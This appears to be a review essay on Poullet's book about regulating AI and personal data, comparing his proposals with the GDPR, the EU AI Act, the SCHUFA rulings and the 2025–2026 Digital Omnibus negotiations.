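Germany's top civil court held that SCHUFA cannot use trade secrecy as a blanket defence and must explain how it weighs each type of data, according to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026). The judges also named six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers, and sent the four cases back to Dresden for a new hearing. The CJEU had declared the right to an explanation "genuine" in February 2025, but its extent was still being litigated more than a year and a half later.

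The right of access through which people obtain an explanation may have limits. Mondaq reports that in March 2026 the CJEU ruled on abusive access requests in *Brillen Rottler*, a dispute between an optician and a man who had asked for his data thirteen days after subscribing to the optician's newsletter.

### When a person makes the final decision

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even when a decision is not based solely on automated processing. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

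An applicant whose file was handled by a clerk can therefore ask for an explanation without first proving that the clerk did nothing. But Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and it gives her no right to have the decision reconsidered. The duty to explain also falls on the organisation that uses the system, and a bank that buys its scores from an agency may lack the information the applicant needs, which was the problem in *SCHUFA*.

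The AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The book's reviewer would have liked to know how Poullet thought this duty could support the right to human intervention under Article 22 of the GDPR. Under Article 14(4) of the AI Act, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of the tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Someone with that training and authority would be well placed to hear an applicant's appeal.

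The two duties can also conflict. If a bank's overseer seriously examines each application before the decision, the decision is no longer based solely on automated processing. The applicant then loses her right under Article 22 to demand human intervention afterwards, even though she may have had no chance to present her case to the overseer. This leaves her better off only if the overseer examined her application well.

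Experiments give some reason to doubt that it will be. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, had 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. This supports Poullet's conclusion that a human check may correct little, though not necessarily his explanation that employees are afraid to correct the system's errors. The participants may not have noticed the bias.

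Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, but the combination improved results where people were already better at the task than the AI. A reviewer is unlikely to have that advantage if they see only the data the model has already processed, but they might if they also hear from the applicant and learn, for instance, that illness delayed the applicant's degree. Poullet's internal appeal would give the reviewer this information and the power to act on it, whereas a clerk who approves scores all day may have neither.

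## What would the book change in the law, and how much of that has happened?

Poullet wants the law to cover more kinds of data, more of the companies that build AI systems and more kinds of harm. He also wants a European body to monitor the risks. The AI Act of 2024 includes most of these ideas, usually in a weaker form. Meanwhile, the EU is negotiating amendments that would loosen parts of the GDPR.

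### Anonymous data and neighbourhood averages

From page 48, Poullet argues that the GDPR's scope is too narrow, partly because it leaves out anonymous data and data about groups. He gives the example of a woman who applies to rent a home. The software that ranks applicants may take into account the average income, schooling and debts of people in her neighbourhood. These figures are anonymous, but they can prevent her from getting the home. If she asks for her data and receives only her own income and address, the answer is incomplete and may mislead her.

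Poullet adds that powerful systems can sometimes trace supposedly anonymous data back to individuals. He would extend the GDPR's rules on information and access to any anonymous data that helps build someone's profile.

The gap is probably smaller than he suggests. Once the landlord's software adds the neighbourhood average to the woman's file and scores her on it, that entry arguably relates to her and so becomes personal data. If the software also makes the decision, the landlord must explain the procedure the software applied to her, which would be hard to do without mentioning the neighbourhood. But the table of averages remains outside the GDPR. No resident can demand a correction, even if the table is ten years out of date, because it is not about any one of them.

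The AI Act can apply to that table because it covers data of every kind. Under Article 10, the data for training and testing a high-risk system must be relevant, sufficiently representative, as free of errors as possible and suited to the place where the system will operate. An organisation that uses such a system has a similar duty under Article 26 for the data it feeds in, as far as it controls them.

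But these duties apply only to high-risk systems, and the Act's list of those does not include tenant selection as such. It covers software that assesses creditworthiness and software that public authorities use to decide on essential benefits. A private landlord's tool that predicts which tenants will complain about repairs would not be covered, even if it relied entirely on neighbourhood averages.

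### Duties for suppliers

The GDPR places its duties on controllers and processors. A company that sells a ready-made dataset or algorithm may be neither a controller nor a processor when the buyer later uses it. The book proposes to bring such intermediaries, including data providers, under the regulation (p. 60).

Poullet gives the example of face-recognition software intended for African countries. If 90 per cent of the images in a test dataset show white European women, its supplier should warn the buyer that the software may work badly on other faces. The supplier might also have to help with testing.

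The AI Act divides responsibility along the supply chain. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses it. Importers and distributors have duties too. The book's reviewer noticed the resemblance in the Commission's 2021 proposal, which still called deployers "users".

In *L'analyse d'impact relative à la protection des données*, Poullet (2023) shows why the provider matters. A company that builds a surgical robot and sells it to hospitals is a controller only for the personal data in its own tests. The hospital is the controller for its patients' data and has to assess the risks, although the company made the important design choices. The AI Act places most duties on the company instead.

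He also found gaps in the proposed definition of a provider, for public authorities that build systems without marketing them and for banks or hospitals that develop a system with a technology company. The adopted Act covers the public authorities, because putting a system into service includes using it oneself. For joint development, it has no category of joint providers equivalent to the GDPR's joint controllers.

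The seller of the face dataset still has few clear duties. Article 25 of the Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies its tools, services or components. It does not mention datasets, so lawyers could argue over whether a collection of images is a component. Most free and open-source components are exempt. The Act does not apply if the company sells the software only in African countries and nobody uses the software's results in the EU.

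Suppliers of large models have clearer obligations. Since August 2025, companies that put new general-purpose models on the EU market have had to publish a summary of the content used to train them. Most must also give technical information to the businesses that build on their models.

### Assessing harm to groups

Under Article 35 of the GDPR, controllers assess high risks themselves. They have to consult the data protection authority only if they conclude that a high risk would remain without further measures. Poullet fears that they will read this condition narrowly. Early drafts of the GDPR required controllers to ask the people concerned for their views, but the final text requires this only "where appropriate". Poullet contrasts these rules with those in the United States, where federal agencies generally have to publish their privacy assessments.

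Article 35 also leaves unclear which harms a controller has to consider. It refers to risks to people's "rights and freedoms". A European Parliament committee tried to add an explicit mention of discrimination, but the amendment failed, although the preamble still mentions discrimination.

The book treats the impact assessment as a way to make AI secure and robust. In *Cinq ans après*, Poullet proposes an "Ethical Values Assessment", which would also cover social justice, the environment and democracy. It could include the GDPR assessment or run alongside it.

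His 2023 chapter explains why the wider assessment could reach a different result. A data protection authority might accept individually priced car insurance because customers gave informed consent, while an equality body might reject it because discounts for some drivers make insurance disproportionately expensive for others.

Poullet's proposal for outside review draws on the European Parliament's October 2020 resolution, which had a draft regulation attached. Under that draft, an independent national body would check high-risk systems in advance, and those that passed would receive a European certificate of ethical compliance. Poullet emphasises that the reviewers would come from several disciplines and interest groups and would repeat their checks at regular intervals.

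Article 27 of the AI Act adopts part of this plan. It was not in the 2021 proposal. Before using most kinds of high-risk system, public bodies and private providers of public services must assess the effects on fundamental rights. So must organisations that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They have to identify:

- how, how often and for how long they will use the system;
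- which people and groups it is likely to affect, and what harm it could do them;
- who will oversee it;
- what they will do if the harm occurs, including how they will handle complaints.

The organisation sends the results to the national market surveillance authority. If its GDPR assessment already covers a point, the new assessment only has to complement it. This largely settles Poullet's question of how the two would fit together.

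The assessment required by Article 27 covers groups, as Poullet wanted, but the requirement has large gaps. A private employer that screens job applicants with AI does not have to do the assessment, and neither does the motor insurer in Poullet's example. The authority receives the results but does not have to approve them. The Act may also not cover police software that marks whole districts as dangerous, because the list of high-risk systems mainly describes ones that assess people.

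Outside review is also rare. For most systems on that list, such as those for recruitment or credit, the provider checks its own compliance and attaches the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity. Only some biometric systems on the list need an independent examiner, although AI in products such as medical devices often goes through those products' existing outside checks.

Poullet quotes a warning by the EU's data protection authorities that a system could carry the CE mark and still be used in breach of the GDPR. The adopted Act addresses this by requiring the provider to declare that a system that processes personal data complies with the GDPR, which still relies on the provider's own statement.

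Another EU law, the Digital Services Act of 2022, came closer to Poullet's model. It requires very large online platforms to assess risks to elections, public debate and fundamental rights every year, and to pay for an independent audit. Poullet had welcomed the proposal in *Cinq ans après*. EU law therefore now has stronger collective safeguards against a scandal like Cambridge Analytica than against a biased recruitment system.

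### A European body on AI risk

The book proposes a multidisciplinary EU structure, similar to the agencies that regulate other risks (pp. 102–103). It would exchange information and good practice, identify new trends, and advise on standards and certification.

The AI Act spreads these tasks over several bodies:

- The AI Board has one representative from each member state and coordinates how they apply the Act.
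- The advisory forum brings in industry, civil society and academics, with the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency as a permanent member.
- The scientific panel consists of independent experts, who can warn about dangerous general-purpose models.
- The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises those models.

The book's reviewer regretted that the Board in the 2021 proposal was not very interdisciplinary. Legislators partly addressed that complaint by later adding the forum and the panel, but both only advise. Together, the four bodies perform most of the functions Poullet had in mind, though none is an independent agency.

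Poullet also rejected the data protection authorities' bid to run the new regulatory system alone. He thought they deserved some priority, but that equality bodies, consumer authorities and others also needed a role, and that they all needed permanent forums for settling their disagreements. Under the adopted Act, national bodies that protect fundamental rights can demand a high-risk AI system's documentation. The proposal would have made the European Data Protection Supervisor a full member of the Board, but under the Act the Supervisor is only an observer.

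### Did Poullet influence these laws?

Poullet and the legislators were drawing on the same debate, so the resemblance between the book and the AI Act does not show that one influenced the other. The Commission's expert group had already published guidelines in 2019 calling for human oversight, good data governance, non-discrimination and attention to society as a whole. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) addressed its recommendation of the same year to everyone with an active role in an AI system's life cycle, including suppliers. In its closing pages, the book comments briefly on the Parliament's resolution, which combined many of these ideas in a draft law.

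His influence is easier to trace in the Council of Europe's recommendation on profiling, which he helped draft and governments adopted in November 2021. Under the February 2021 draft, organisations should ensure the quality of all data used for profiling, including non-personal data, and a multidisciplinary team should regularly assess high-risk profiling and consult the people profiled.

Poullet quotes Article 3.12 of the final text, under which a controller who acquires data or algorithms should obtain the documents needed to check their quality and suitability. This addresses his concern about suppliers but puts the duty on the buyer. The recommendation does not bind states, so a seller that refuses to provide the documents does not break the law merely by ignoring the recommendation.

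### What can a victim of discrimination do in court?

The book's reviewer objected that Poullet neglects judicial protection. A biased decision can breach the GDPR, the AI Act and the EU's equality directives, and the book does not explain which a victim should rely on.

Suppose the woman who applied for a home belongs to an ethnic minority, and using the neighbourhood average mainly disadvantages people of her origin. Under the GDPR, she can demand her data, go to court and claim damages. If the AI Act covers the software, she can also complain to a market surveillance authority, but the Act gives her no claim for damages. The most direct route is the EU's race equality directive, which covers housing offered to the public. If she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the landlord has to prove there was none.

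Establishing those facts is the hard part, because she needs to know how the software treated other applicants, and the GDPR gives her access only to her own data. Poullet observed in *Vers un droit européen de l'intelligence artificielle* (2021) that the Commission had left liability to later legislation. The Commission proposed a directive in 2022 that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, but withdrew it in 2025.

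The reviewer's objection is therefore justified. Poullet relies mostly on assessments, authorities and appeals within the company. These may prevent some discrimination, but they do not give a victim the evidence needed to win a case. The Council of Europe draft would have helped more by requiring the company to disprove discrimination whenever there were signs of it.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR, the AI Act and other digital laws to reduce costs for business. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the promised saving at €5 billion by 2029. Poullet wrote all the texts discussed here before the package appeared, so we can only infer from his earlier arguments where he might agree with it.

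The Commission's proposed definition of personal data moves directly away from Poullet's position. Information would not be personal data for a company that has no realistic means of identifying the person, even if another company could. A firm that analyses tenants' payment records under code numbers might then fall outside the GDPR, even though the landlords who supply the records know the tenants' names. The proposal builds on a 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about coded data.

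Member states did not accept this change. They agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that they want to keep the present definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. That would avoid shrinking a scope that Poullet already considers too narrow.

It is harder to say whether the Commission's proposal on AI training follows Poullet's recommendations. The Commission would state in the GDPR that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, unless people's rights outweigh that interest or another law requires consent. Poullet also prefers other legal bases to individual consent. The Commission would let people object without giving reasons, and Poullet had proposed a similar right for cases where companies pass data or profiles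 to others.

But the Commission would also relax the ban on processing sensitive data. Developers would have to try to keep such data out of their training sets and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they could keep the data but would have to prevent the system from revealing it. This would solve a problem for developers who train on web pages, but it conflicts with the strict protection Poullet wants for sensitive information.

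The Commission's version of Article 22 would make automated decisions easier by replacing the right not to be subject to them with a list of situations in which they are allowed. It would also let a company call such a decision "necessary" for a contract even if an employee could have made it. A bank, for example, would no longer have to explain why it needs software for work its loan officers used to do. Poullet already thought the exceptions would cover most AI systems, so the proposal clearly moves away from his position.

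Another amendment would define scientific research in the GDPR for the first time, as Wyber (2026) points out in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*. The definition affects purpose limitation, because the GDPR treats reuse of data for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if there are suitable safeguards. The Commission's definition includes research with a commercial interest, so companies could invoke this rule more often. Poullet, by contrast, wanted a strict reading of compatibility.

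Supporters of these changes argue that the present rules are needlessly complicated. Ireland's foreign and trade minister, Helen McEntee, said that the member states' version would simplify them while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv argues in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* ("The Council backs away from simplifying GDPR rules") that the package has moved in entirely the wrong direction.

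Critics think even the member states' version goes too far. Rudl (2026) objects in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection") that it would make data easier to use, often at the expense of privacy. Wyber reports that more than 130 civil society groups and unions had already called the package the largest rollback of digital rights the EU has attempted.

Berjon raises a different objection in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, arguing that businesses invest where the rules are clear and dependable. He thinks a few of the Commission's changes would really simplify the rules, but more of them would work against the Commission's own aims.

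None of the GDPR amendments had become law by early December 2026. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments of their own, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* of the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a common text.

The change to the AI Act's timetable moved faster because the Commission had put it in a separate proposal. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late. The Commission wanted to tie the start of the duties to the arrival of the standards, with final deadlines in case they took too long. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead: 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated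 products. On that timetable, a bank that scores loan applicants does not have to assess the effects on their fundamental rights under Article 27 until more than seven years after Poullet's book came out.
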